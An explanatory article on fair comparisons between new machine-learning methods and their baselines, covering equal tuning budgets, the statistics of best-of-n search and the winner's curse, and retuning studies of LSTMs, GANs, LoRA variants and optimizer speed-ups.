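# Equal tuning and equal budgets when a new method is compared with its baselines

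## What has to be equal when a method is compared with a baseline

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing or simpler method that researchers run beside a new one to show how much the new one adds. Nearly every paper that proposes a method includes such a comparison. The result depends partly on how good the methods are and partly on how much work went into each of them before the final scores, and the inventors of the new method usually do that work. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) call this a conflict of interest in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*. They think it does damage even when everyone acts in good faith, because an experiment involves many small choices and it is easy to make one that happens to favor the new method.

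Suppose a team has a new way of training a language model to mark support emails as urgent or not urgent. It runs the method under 100 configurations, keeps the best one, and gets 84% of the test emails right. Then it downloads the standard method, runs it once with the default settings, and gets 82%. The team reports a gain of two percentage points.

The two points show that the new method after 100 attempts beat the standard method after one. A reader who has the same kind of emails and no time to experiment could even act on that result. But the team will claim in the abstract that the new method is better, and that claim also requires the standard method's score after 100 attempts of its own, which is missing. It might be 82%, if the defaults were already about as good as that method gets, or 86%, in which case the standard method would be ahead. The team's results table is consistent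 with both.

### Trials, search spaces and two kinds of data

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses, rather than one learned in training. An example is the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move at each training step. A trial is one configuration of a method, run and scored during tuning. The search space is the set of configurations that tuning may choose from, such as all learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01.

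Tuning also needs examples to score the trials on, called the selection data or, in many papers, a validation set. The test data are separate examples for the final score, and the team should not look at them until it has chosen a trial. In the email case, the team might rank its 100 trials on 500 labelled emails and then score the winner once on another 500. If the team uses the same 500 emails for both, the winner's score comes out too high.

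Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, divides hyperparameters into three groups. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are those the researcher has to optimize before the comparison can be fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay the same throughout, and each fixed value adds a caveat to the conclusion. In the guide's example, the experiment tests whether a network with more hidden layers makes fewer errors, so the number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value generally depends on the architecture, and the researcher has to tune it again for each number of layers.

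For the team with the emails, the scientific hyperparameter is the choice of method, and nearly everything else is a nuisance hyperparameter. Copying the new method's learning rate to the baseline would not help much, and it could treat the two methods very unequally. Google warns that the learning rates that work well for two different optimizers can differ by several orders of magnitude.

Dahl and colleagues argue that most training algorithms are templates, which can't be run until someone sets their hyperparameters. To compare two templates, a researcher must fix either the hyperparameter values or a procedure for finding them, and that procedure, including its search space, then counts as part of the method. On this view, a team that tunes its new method but runs the standard method with someone else's defaults is comparing the new method plus a search with the standard method plus those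 defaults, rather than comparing the two methods themselves.

### Five budgets

The number of tuning trials is the most visible thing that can differ between a method and its baseline. Differences in training compute, labelled data, inference compute or human effort can also produce a gap in the results.

Unequal tuning is usually less obvious than 100 trials against one. Suppose a team tries the same three learning rates for both methods, but the new method also has a mixing weight, and the team tries five values of it with each learning rate. The new method then gets 15 trials and the baseline three, yet the team can truthfully report that it tried the same learning rates for both. Even an equal number of candidates equalizes neither the coverage of the search space nor the time that tuning takes, as Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, a benchmark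 of two optimizers. For example, twenty trials cover a space with one hyperparameter well but barely cover a space with six.

Training compute is the computation used to produce the finished model. A team might train its own method for ten passes over the data and the baseline for three, because three is the default. The difference is less visible when the new method starts from a network that took a week to train and the team doesn't count that week. Training both methods for the same number of steps can also be unequal. If one update takes twice as long with the new method as with the baseline, the new method gets twice the training time.

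Both methods should have the same amount of labelled data. The difference is obvious when a classifier gets 2,000 labelled emails and a prompt contains four. Readers can easily miss it when both methods train on the same 1,000 emails but the new method uses another 500 to choose its settings. Somebody had to label those 500 as well, and the baseline could have trained on them.

Inference compute is the computation a finished system uses each time it answers a question. In a debate set-up, for example, three copies of a model might answer a question, see one another's answers, and answer again. That takes six calls to the model, and the last three have longer inputs because they include the earlier answers. If the baseline is a single call, the debate might win because the copies exchange arguments or simply because it gets more attempts. A majority vote over six independent answers would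 be a more informative baseline, though it would still use slightly less compute than the debate.

Human effort is the hardest of these to quantify. It includes prompt effort, which is the number of prompts someone writes and tests before choosing one for the baseline, and the work put into them. A team may spend two weeks reading its own system's outputs and adjusting it, then write a one-line prompt for the baseline on the last afternoon. Human effort also includes the quality of the baseline's code. Suppose the team rewrites the standard method from its published description but forgets to lower the learning rate during training, and the baseline loses three points as a result. The team would probably catch the same mistake in its own method, because a disappointing score would lead it to look for a bug. Even an honest team is less likely to look for one when the baseline scores poorly,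 because that is the result it hoped for.

Dahl and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to quantify the tuning that goes into developing a training algorithm. They give the example of a researcher who tries 1,000 methods on a few tasks and finds one that seems to work without much tuning. In that case, the researcher did the tuning by choosing among the methods.

The budgets also depend on one another. Twenty trials of five hours each use 100 hours of compute, which would also be enough for 50 trials of two hours. Labels used for selection are no longer available for training. A person who rewrites a prompt ten times and checks each version on labelled examples has used effort, labels and inference compute, and has run ten trials, even if nobody recorded them as trials.

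### Tuning parity and compute matching

Most attempts to make a comparison fair involve tuning parity or compute matching. Tuning parity means giving the proposed method and its baselines comparable opportunity to reach good settings. Compute matching means comparing methods that use the same amount of training or inference computation.

"Comparable opportunity" is deliberately loose because there are several ways to provide it. *PyHopper* (2022), a paper about a software tool for tuning, lists three ways, which are to give each method the same running time for tuning, the same number of tuning steps, or the same predefined sequence of candidate settings. Two methods can be treated equally by one of these measures and unequally by another. Under an equal time limit, a method whose trials run faster gets more of them, and a shared sequence of candidates may contain good values for one method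 and none for the other. The right measure depends on the claim the comparison is meant to support.

Matching compute also requires a unit. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) counts calls to the model, while *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts tokens, the words or word fragments that language models read and produce. Calls are easier to count, but tokens are fairer when some calls are much longer than others, as in the second round of the debate.

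Equal tuning doesn't guarantee equal compute, or the reverse. Suppose the final training run of each email classifier takes two hours on the same hardware. The two reported models used the same training compute, but one is the best of 100 attempts and the other is a single attempt. Now suppose each method gets 100 trials in a sensible search space, but the new one samples nine answers per email while the baseline samples one. The tuning is equal, but the new method needs nine times as much compute to use.

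### Three faults that equal budgets do not repair

Other things can go wrong in the same results table, and it helps to keep them apart from unequal tuning, because the remedies differ.

A baseline may be missing altogether. Suppose the team compares its training method only with other training methods. It won't learn that simply asking the model in a prompt whether an email is urgent gets 88%, however many trials it gives the baselines it included. To find that out, it has to think of the prompt as a baseline and run it.

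The test set may be contaminated: the model may have trained on the test emails or near copies of them. Both methods then score too high, and the gap between them is hard to interpret, since one method may only be better at bringing out what the model has memorised. The remedy is fresh test data. Choosing the winning trial by its test score is a related mistake, but it does interact with tuning, because a longer search gives more chances of a high test score by luck.

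Results also vary with the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator and so determines such things as the order of the training examples. Three runs of the standard method that differ only in their seed might score 80.7%, 82.0% and 83.5%, so a two-point gap between single runs is very weak evidence of a real difference. This noise can favour either method and averages out over more runs, whereas unequal tuning favours the method that was tuned more, however many runs there are. With 50 seeds per method, the team could put a narrow error bar around its two-point gap, but it would still be comparing a tuned method with an untuned one.

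### Techniques that recur

The language model cases use a handful of techniques, each of which is sometimes the proposed method and sometimes the baseline. Activation steering, probes and sparse autoencoders all work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model is a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The blocks within each layer compute something from this vector and add the result back to it, as described in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

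Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. The researcher picks a layer and replaces its activation *h* with *h* + α*w*, in the notation of *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Here *w* is a vector that represents a concept, and α is the steering coefficient that scales it. One simple way to obtain *w* is to average the activations over texts that express the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. The layer and the coefficient both need tuning.

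A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's labeled activations. The simplest kind learns a single direction, takes its dot product with an activation, and converts the result into a probability that a concept is present. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The researcher has to choose settings such as the layer, the tokens, and the strength of the penalty against overfitting.

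A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few active features out of many, often thousands, and to rebuild the activations from those few. Its training needs no labels. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, so they can use it as a detector or add its direction to the activations as a steering vector. They have to find the right feature first, and labelled examples help with that.

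Full fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new examples and allows every weight to change. The researcher has to choose at least a learning rate, a batch size and a number of passes over the data.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers. LoRA requires choosing the rank, a scaling factor and which matrices to correct, in addition to the settings that full fine-tuning already has.

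Prompting, the baseline for many of these techniques, is tuned by changing the wording, and every wording that someone writes and tests is a trial. This tuning is easy to miss in a table of hyperparameters, because prompting has no learning rate or layer to choose.

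## Why a larger search produces a higher score

Tuning keeps the best of several scores. The best of a hundred scores is usually higher than the best of five, even when the two methods being tuned are identical. Basic probability theory gives the size of this difference, so a reader can ask whether a reported gain is larger than the extra trials alone would have produced.

### The best of n trials

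Suppose a researcher draws configurations of a method at random from its search space, trains a model with each, and scores the models on the selection data. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a single trial scores *x* or less. The best of *n* trials scores *x* or less only if all *n* do, and because the draws are independent, the probability of that is *F*(*x*)ⁿ. For instance, if 90% of configurations score below 83%, the best of five has a 59% chance of falling below 83%, and the best of 100 has a chance of about 3 in 100,000.

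The mean of this distribution is the expected best score after *n* trials:

E[best of *n*] = ∫ *x* d*F*(*x*)ⁿ

A plot of this mean against *n* is the method's tuning curve. It never falls, and it usually flattens as *n* grows.

Suppose two methods differ only in name, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
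|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0% |

If one method gets 100 trials and the other gets five, the expected gap is about 2.7 points. The method with 100 trials will also win about 95% of the time, since each of the 105 trials is equally likely to be the best and 100 of them belong to that method. Repeating the comparison on several datasets would therefore give a consistent winner, which many readers would take as strong evidence that it is the better method.

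The gap is proportional to the spread of the scores. With a standard deviation of half a point, it would be only 0.7 points, so unequal tuning matters most for methods that are sensitive to their settings. Early trials raise the best score much more than later ones, so fifteen more trials for the less-tuned method would close slightly over half of the gap.

The team with the support emails ran 100 trials of its own method and one trial of the standard method at its default settings, and found a gain of two points. If scores had a standard deviation of two points across trials and the default settings were no better than a random draw, this comparison would show an average gain of five points even between two identical methods. Default settings are usually better than a random draw, so five is probably too high, but the larger search could easily account for the two-point gain.

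### Estimating the curve from finished trials

A team that has finished *B* random trials can estimate the tuning curve up to *B* without running anything more, as Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues showed in *Show Your Work* (2019). They replace *F* with the observed share of trials at or below each score. With the scores sorted from the lowest, *v*₁, to the highest, *v*_B, the estimate is a weighted average in which the *j*th score has the weight

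(*j*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*j* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ

For example, suppose five trials scored 78, 80, 81, 82 and 84. For *n* = 2 the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 82.1. For *n* = 1 all the weights are equal, and the estimate is the average, 81.

The formula's estimate is slightly low because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that it underestimates the expected best score, on average, whenever *n* is greater than one and the scores vary. They recommend averaging the best score over every set of *n* different trials. The example has ten pairs of trials, and the average of their higher scores is 82.4.

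The bias can change which model appears better. Tang and colleagues simulated tuning for two document classifiers, a simple feed-forward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time. With 25 finished trials, the simple network's biased curve was higher for *n* between 20 and 25, although the LSTM's true curve was higher there. They also tested the usual confidence intervals for such curves, which are computed by resampling the finished trials. With 50 finished trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20. A tuning curve is least reliable at its right-hand end, where it depends on a few top scores. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, compares three estimators on variance and mean squared error as well as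 bias.

This assumes random search. When a person adjusts the settings after seeing each result, each trial depends on the earlier ones, so *F*(*x*)ⁿ is no longer the distribution of the best score.

Real tuning curves can cross. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and the neural network had the higher one for larger budgets. After 50 trials, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network. Two papers that gave both methods equal budgets, one with five trials each and the other with 50, would probably disagree about which method was better.

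Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning lay behind published results. The paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, proposed a graph-based model and compared it with three others. To match the published score in expectation, the simplest baseline needed two random trials and the proposed model needed 20. With a large budget, all four models did substantially better than their published scores, and the best model depended on the budget. These estimates are only suggestive, because they depend on the search space that Dodge and colleagues chose, and the actual number of trials is unknown because the SciTail paper didn't report its tuning. Such omissions were normal at the time. Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 conference, 10% gave the number of trials.

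### What survives on new data

A configuration can get a high selection score because it is better than the others, in which case it will also do better on new data. It can also get one by luck, because the selection data happened to contain examples it gets right or because the training run happened to go well. This luck doesn't carry over to new data, so the winner's selection score is too high on average, a bias called the winner's curse.

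A simple model separates the two. Write each trial's selection score as

score = μ + *T* + *E*

where μ is the method's average, *T* is how much better or worse than average the configuration really is, and *E* is noise. Let *T* and *E* be independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances *t*² and *s*², and let the noise be independent from one trial to the next. The researcher sees only the sum *T* + *E*, which has variance *t*² + *s*². The covariance of *T* with that sum is *t*², so the best prediction of *T* from the sum is

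E[*T* | score] = *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) × (score − μ)

The search picks the winner by score alone, so the same prediction holds for the winner. On new data, the winner keeps, on average, the fraction *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) of its apparent gain.

In the example with 100 trials against five, the total variance is 4. Suppose that 3 of that comes from real differences between trials and 1 from noise, so that three quarters of the best trial's advantage remains on new data. The best of 100 trials scores 5.0 points above average on the selection data and 3.8 points above average on new data. For the best of five, the figures are 2.3 and 1.7. The gap between the two identical methods therefore falls from 2.7 points to 2.0.

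A clean test set therefore removes the winner's curse but, at least with these numbers, leaves most of the larger search's advantage. The remaining two points are a real gain for a user, but they come from finding better settings, and the other method would have gained them too with 100 trials.

The share of the variance that is noise depends largely on the amount of selection data. An accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points when measured on 500 emails and 0.9 points when measured on 2,000. These figures overstate the noise that matters for choosing a configuration, because configurations of the same method tend to get the same emails wrong, and the luck they share raises or lowers all their scores together.

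### Demonstrations from 2017 and 2021

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, asked whether newer language-modelling architectures were better than the LSTM, which dates from 1997. They retuned the LSTM and two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and one designed by an automated search called NAS. An automatic tuner set six or seven hyperparameters for each, and the search for one LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The scores below are perplexities on the test set of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

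| Architecture | Published result, with number of weights | After retuning, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first, and it also had the best score on a second collection, Wikitext-2, with 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the highway network. On a third, the LSTM and the highway network were nearly equal. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved less than the LSTM because its inventors had already tuned it more extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They can't rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs, and they changed some details of the models as well as the settings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of extra trials. But another group working in parallel reached 57.3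 with an LSTM of the same size, so the LSTM's improvement is less likely to be a peculiarity of one set-up.

They also retrained the chosen models with new random seeds to check how much of the improvement was luck. The winners' selection scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns, and run-to-run variation was about 0.4 perplexity on the Penn Treebank. Lucky training runs therefore contributed a few tenths of a point to the winner's curse, while retuning had improved the LSTM by more than ten points, so nearly all of the gain persisted across seeds.

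Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did something similar for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other, one to produce images and one to tell them from real images. They compared seven GAN variants and one other type of image generator on four image datasets. Nearly all the models shared one basic architecture, and each got 100 random configurations per dataset. To reduce the role of luck, they retrained each winning configuration 50 times with different seeds and reported the average.

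No GAN variant was best everywhere, and Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, one of the two original versions. The tuning curves also showed that a variant that looked worse could overtake a better-looking one if it had a larger budget. Lucic and colleagues suggest that improvements can come from compute and tuning more than from changes to the algorithm.

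Their results support this only in part, because some large differences remained after 100 trials. On the CelebA dataset of celebrity faces, the WGAN GP variant had an error score of 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN had 55.0 (lower is better). On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, WGAN GP had 20.3 and the non-saturating GAN had 6.8. The study is good evidence against a general ranking of the variants, but it doesn't show that they perform equally well on a given dataset.

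Both of these studies had to choose a search space, and that choice can decide the result even if every method gets the same number of trials. *F* describes only the scores within the search space, so more trials bring the best score closer to the top of *F* but can't reach settings outside the space. Suppose a baseline works best with a learning rate near 0.0003 and a new method works best near 0.01. If a team searches between 0.001 and 0.1 for both, the new method will probably win, but if it searches between 0.00001 and 0.001, the baseline probably will. Running 1,000 trials of each instead of 100 would only make the team more confident in the result for the range it chose.

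Cooper and colleagues (2021) analyze this problem formally in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, and the argument also appears in a later thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). They define a procedure made up of a set of tuning runs and a rule for drawing conclusions from the logs. They then imagine an evil demon, borrowed from Descartes, who wants to mislead a researcher about which of two algorithms is better. The demon can succeed just by choosing how the search is set up, because every score in the log may be genuine even though a different set-up would have led to the opposite conclusion. Careless researchers can mislead themselves in the same way by accident. A practical check is to widen or move the search ranges and see whether the same algorithm still wins.

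### Prompts, programs and test-set tuning in 2026

The same statistics apply when people tune prompts on a benchmark. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the winner's curse with 11 open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two tuners, random search and DSPy (a tool that optimizes prompts and small language-model programs), each with four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens.

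Their correction, called SIREN, starts after the search ends. It freezes the shortlist of candidate prompts and randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half ten times. In each split, the scores on one half set each candidate's weight, and the scores on the other half are averaged using those weights. SIREN reports the mean over the ten splits, with a confidence interval that accounts for the selection step.

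Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with scoring all the candidates on the whole pool and reporting the highest score. On the maths questions, the highest score exceeded their reference value by an average of 3.1 points with random search and 1.4 with DSPy. On the law questions, the figures were 1.9 and 1.0. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points in all four cases.

Most of those gaps come from how the reference value is calculated rather than from a winner's curse. The reference value uses SIREN's weighting rule, which gives nearly equal weights with the settings in the main experiments. A prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, and the best prompt on a list should beat the average.

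In a more informative comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured each reporting method against fresh-data performance under its own rule. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. So in these experiments the winner's curse was small when the shortlist was scored on a separate pool of questions. It could be larger for a team that reports the scores from the search itself. In the paper's simulations, the bias grew with the number of candidates, as the formula for the best of *n* predicts.

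In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of breaking the rule against choosing settings by their test scores. They trained 36,000 models on two image-style benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight architectures on each. In every run they split the data afresh, drew 30 random configurations, and trained a model with each. From these 30 models they picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, then compared the test scores of the two.

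Choosing the configuration on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller dataset for recognising paraphrases. That difference fits the model above, in which less data means more noise. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same configuration. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on a separate set of 2,000 images, the advantage of the models chosen on the test set became indistinguishable from noise.

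The rankings hardly changed. All eight architectures kept their places on three of the five benchmarks. On each of the other two, one adjacent pair swapped places, and the difference between the two architectures was far smaller than the variation between runs. The paper concludes that researchers can tune on the test set as long as they say so and do it for every method. It adds that its results cover random search with 30 trials, and that searches which learn from earlier results might overfit more.

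Every architecture in the study had 30 trials and the same access to the test labels, so they all got a similar upward bias, which mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If one method had 100 trials and the other had five, the biases would differ and wouldn't cancel, so the study doesn't show that unequal tuning is harmless. It also measures only the noise in the selection score, not the advantage of having found better settings, which made up most of the gap in the worked example.

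Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking that holds under equal tuning. In the paper's MRPC results, DeBERTa scored 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data, and 87.2% and 87.1% when both were tuned on the test set. But a paper that tuned RoBERTa on the test set and DeBERTa on validation data would report 87.1% for RoBERTa and 86.2% for DeBERTa, and conclude that RoBERTa was better.

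## Low-rank fine-tuning and pretraining optimizers after retuning

Giving every method the same learning rate can heavily favour one of them, even though each gets exactly one trial. Comparisons with LoRA, which trains a small correction to a model's frozen weights, are an example. Dozens of papers have proposed improved versions of LoRA, but most didn't tune the learning rate of plain LoRA. Two groups tuned it in 2026 and found that plain LoRA does about as well as most of the variants.

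### An 11-point gain at one learning rate

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on 100,000 maths examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They ran plain LoRA and 20 variants at eight learning rates each, between 0.000001 and 0.001, and kept nearly everything else fixed.

At the lowest learning rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA scored 52.82%. A paper that used this rate for both methods could truthfully report a gain of 11 points. But at 0.0001, plain LoRA scored 75.51%, and the best variant in the sweep, LoRA+, scored 75.59%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so LoRA+ answered one more question correctly. Plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants, both here and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where only two variants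 beat it, both marginally.

LoRA-GA's 11-point lead over plain LoRA was measured at a learning rate of 0.000001, which is too low for both methods but hurts plain LoRA more. Nobody has to train at that rate, and LoRA-GA itself scored 72.02% at 0.00005.

Suppose that a variant behaves exactly like plain LoRA at a learning rate *k* times higher. If *f*(η) is plain LoRA's accuracy at learning rate η, the variant's accuracy is *f*(*k*η). Accuracy typically rises with the learning rate up to a best value, then falls. The variant reaches the same peak accuracy as plain LoRA, but at a rate *k* times lower. The variant therefore scores higher at a shared rate below both peaks, and plain LoRA scores higher at one above both. A paper that tests only one rate could report an apparent gain for either method.

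Shared settings can also hurt the new method. He and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly blanks out part of a layer's input during training. Most methods' scores hardly changed, but LoRA-GA's fell from 72.02% to 51.33%, so they switched dropout off for the main comparison. If they had kept it on for every method, LoRA-GA would have looked far worse than plain LoRA.

### Ten methods, each at its own learning rate

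In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Five change the correction's starting values, three change its structure, and one changes how the optimizer updates it. The experiments used four models, Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, whose names give their sizes in billions of weights. The tasks were maths, code, commonsense questions and following instructions.

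The search grid had four learning rates for every factor of ten. For Qwen3-0.6B on maths, it had 13 rates, from 0.000002 to 0.002. The table gives the accuracy of five of the methods in that experiment, averaged over three training runs. The first two columns of scores show the results a paper would have reported if it had used one rate for every method.

| Method | All at 0.0000063 | All at 0.0002 | Each at its best rate | Best rate |
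|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 31.94% | 49.60% | 49.60% | 0.0002 |
| DoRA | 39.29% | 49.33% | 49.45% | 0.00011 |
| Init[AB] | 41.20% | 48.51% | 49.29% | 0.00011 |
| MiLoRA | 43.37% | 48.22% | 49.17% | 0.000063 |
| PiSSA | 48.11% | 43.84% | 49.43% | 0.00002 |

PiSSA beats plain LoRA by 16 points at the low rate, loses by six at the high one, and trails by 0.17 points when each method has its own rate. This is close to the idealised case above with *k* = 10. Plain LoRA came within one point of its best score at five of the 13 rates and PiSSA at four, so PiSSA isn't less sensitive to the learning rate either.

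When each of the ten methods used its best learning rate, the highest and lowest scores were 0.84 points apart. Lee and colleagues chose these rates by test score, which biases the scores upward, but they searched the same grid for every method, so the bias should mostly cancel in the comparison.

Only one other experiment tested all ten methods. It used commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B, and every method peaked at around 37%. The remaining experiments compared plain LoRA with four variants, except on instruction following, where they compared it only with DoRA. The five methods' peaks differed by at most 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B on maths, 0.43 for Llama-2-7B on maths, 1.75 for Llama-2-7B on code and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on maths.

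The code result is less favourable to plain LoRA than the others, because plain LoRA came last, 1.75 points behind the best method. That comparison used a batch size of 128 (128 examples per update), but Lee and colleagues also tried 16. If each method gets its better batch size as well as its best learning rate, plain LoRA scores 37.55% and the leader, Init[AB], scores 38.43%. This halves the gap to 0.88 points and moves plain LoRA from last place to third. These are single runs, so even the remaining gap may be noise.

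Lee and colleagues also checked how common untuned baselines are in 64 papers that propose LoRA variants, 54 of which had appeared at major conferences or in journals. They counted the learning rate as tuned if a paper tried at least three values for plain LoRA on a model of the relevant kind. By that standard, 46 of the 64 papers didn't tune it. One paper tuned both the learning rate and the batch size of plain LoRA and also compared the methods at different ranks.

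### Why the best learning rates differ

Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates through the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In the simplest case, a model has one weight θ and the loss is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent with the learning rate η changes the weight to

θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

With η = 1/λ, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. With η above 2/λ, each step overshoots so far that the weight ends up further from the minimum. Ten times the curvature therefore requires about a tenth of the learning rate.

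A real model has many weights, and the curvature of the loss depends on the direction in which they move. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. That direction limits the learning rate because steps overshoot there first as the learning rate increases.

For the variants that change the starting values, Lee and colleagues estimated this eigenvalue for each layer at the start of training. In Qwen3-0.6B, the eigenvalue for PiSSA was about ten times that for plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower. Init[AB] and MiLoRA had eigenvalues about twice that of plain LoRA, and their best rates were 1.8 and 3.2 times lower. For OLoRA and LoRA-GA, the eigenvalue was up to 100 times higher and the best rate was 18 times lower.

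The structure of LoRA makes this plausible. LoRA writes the correction as a matrix product *BA*, so a small change Δ*A* in *A* changes the correction by *B*Δ*A*. The same step therefore changes the model more when the entries of *B* are larger. Plain LoRA starts with *B* = 0, so changes to *A* have no effect at first. PiSSA starts *B* and *A* from the strongest components of the pretrained weight matrix and subtracts those components from the frozen part to keep the model's initial behaviour unchanged. Its entries are larger than plain LoRA's, so the same step changes the model more.

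He et al. give a related explanation for LoRA-GA, whose initial gradients are about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's. Gradient size can't be the full explanation, because both studies trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its recent size. The argument from the product *BA* still applies with AdamW, because it is about how much a step of a given size changes the model.

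The curvature account predicts the order of the best learning rates better than their exact values, as the gap between 100 and 18 shows. It does not yet cover variants such as DoRA, which can begin training in the same state as plain LoRA and which Lee and colleagues leave for future work. The account is mainly useful for choosing a search range when comparing methods. If a variant starts with much higher curvature than the baseline, its range should extend to lower learning rates.

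### The gains that remain

A few small differences remain after tuning, and they depend on the rank of the correction. On Gemma-3-1B at rank 8, DoRA beat plain LoRA by 1.1 points on maths and 0.95 on code. Init[AB]'s largest gains were at rank 128, at 0.52 points on maths and 1.26 on code. On maths, PiSSA was as much as 1.67 points worse than plain LoRA at ranks up to 32, but 0.22 points better at rank 128 and 0.33 points better at rank 256.

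DoRA's advantage at low rank is probably the most credible of these, because it appears on both tasks and DoRA's inventors also reported it. But it still deserves some caution, because four variants, seven ranks and two tasks give 56 comparisons with plain LoRA, and the largest of 56 differences will look impressive even if none is real. At rank 128, the best maths scores on Gemma-3-1B had standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 points across three runs, so the smaller gains are well within run-to-run variation.

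Some variants may also be better than they appeared after retuning. Lee and colleagues took most of their fixed settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, from PiSSA's code, although DoRA, MiLoRA and Init[AB] originally used a different schedule. They also mention LoRA-One, a variant they did not test. Its inventors swept the learning rate thoroughly and still reported a gain of about two points on Llama. Variants might also have other advantages, such as making the model forget less of what it had already learned. The results so far cover text models of up to 13 billion weights, so it's an open question whether plain LoRA keeps up with the variants in much larger ones.

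A user has to weigh any gain in accuracy against the extra time and memory a method needs. In timings by He and colleagues on the same GPU, plain LoRA took 4 hours and 42 minutes, while LoRAMoE, which trains several corrections and chooses among them for each input, took 36 hours and 31 minutes. In that time, plain LoRA could finish seven runs, nearly the whole sweep of eight learning rates. DoRA needed 75% more memory than plain LoRA, though there are ways to reduce that.

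### Measuring the speed-up of an optimizer

Cost is the main concern in pretraining, where a model learns from a very large body of text and a single run can be too expensive to repeat. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Its inventors usually claim only that it reaches the same loss sooner, not that it produces a better final model.

There are two ways to match training compute. A researcher can give both optimizers the same amount and compare their losses, or pick a loss *L* and compare the amounts needed to reach it. The second gives the speed-up:

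speed-up = (compute the baseline needs to reach *L*) / (compute the new optimizer needs to reach *L*)

If the baseline needs 1,000 GPU-hours and the new optimizer needs 800, the speed-up is 1.25. A speed-up of 2 saves half the compute, one of 1.4 saves 29%, and one of 1.1 saves 9%.

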